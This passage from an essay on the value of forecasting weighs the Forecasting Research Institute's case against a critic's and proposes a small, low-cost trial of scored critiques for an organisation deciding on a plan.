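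The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of the institute's influence is confidential. The institute says it has informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models and advised senior American national security officials. The public example it gave was its 2022 tournament, in which forecasters expected AI systems to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks had little bearing on disagreements about AI's impact. These results partly inspired Coefficient Giving to offer funding for better benchmarks.

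The chief executive suggested comparing forecasting with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also hard to trace. The reply conceded that forecasters had a poor record on AI progress and that researchers still struggled to make conditional policy forecasts fit decision-makers' needs. But AI might soon make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and results over the next few years should show whose forecasts to trust.

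Neither side has strong evidence. A lack of public successes doesn't show that forecasting has had none, particularly if clients insist on secrecy. But readers can't check a confidential success, and the benchmark example shows only that forecasts influenced a decision, not that they improved it. Both writers disclosed an interest. The chief executive's job depends on forecasting, and the trader would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. One researcher in the discussion was planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would be better evidence than either side has now.

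Funders have partly moved in the critic's direction. Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. A commenter put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million.

### Deciding whether to score critiques

An organisation that finds the trader's case convincing should start with a decision it has to make, such as whether to endorse the compact or fund work on it, and score a critique only if some possible forecast would change that decision. If forecasts have a 5% chance of moving a $1 million grant to something 20% more useful, they are worth about $10,000, and an exercise that costs more isn't worth running for that grant alone. The organisation shouldn't build its own platform, since several already exist.

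If the institute is right, the benefits are real but hard to see from outside, so the organisation should keep the evidence that the institute can't publish. Before it sees the forecasts, it writes down what it would do without them, and afterwards it records what it did and why. If it reviews many plans, it could randomly choose half to get scored critiques, then compare how often each group leads to an amendment or a changed decision. It should also invest in conditional questions and in panels that include experts, because the institute finds that decision-makers often value conditional forecasts of policies most.

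A superforecaster at Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has made many forecasting grants, offered a third view in the discussion. They thought refining accuracy further was pointless, because no important institution would respond differently to 63% and 65%. They saw more benefit in writing useful questions, finding the critical disagreements and making people's judgments comparable before anyone gives a number. Nearly everyone interviewed about a grant to a security think tank saw good forecasts as almost a side effect of that work. On this view, much of the value of the compact exercise came when the critic and the supporter turned "toothless" into two claims and discovered that they disagreed about both.

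The exercise mainly takes people's time. A forecaster who helped to run a survey of hundreds of people on AI progress in 2026 logged 18 hours setting it up, and guessed that others had spent 20 to 60 more. The forecaster called the decision to run it borderline and worried that people read too much into a ranking based on so few questions. Resolving the questions takes less time. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) found that a person with AI assistance typically needed 6 to 12 minutes per question, though the hardest took up to 55. Writing good questions still takes the most work, and in the conditional trees study it took a whole team.

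A sensible trial would cover one plan that the organisation is about to decide on, with three or four critiques and at most a dozen questions. That is probably too few questions to reach odds of 20 to 1, so the organisation shouldn't judge the trial by who wins. Within a few months it can see whether the critics accepted the questions, whether the plan's author changed anything, and whether the forecasts altered its decision. If none of these happened, it has little reason to run a second trial, even if the scores later prove informative.
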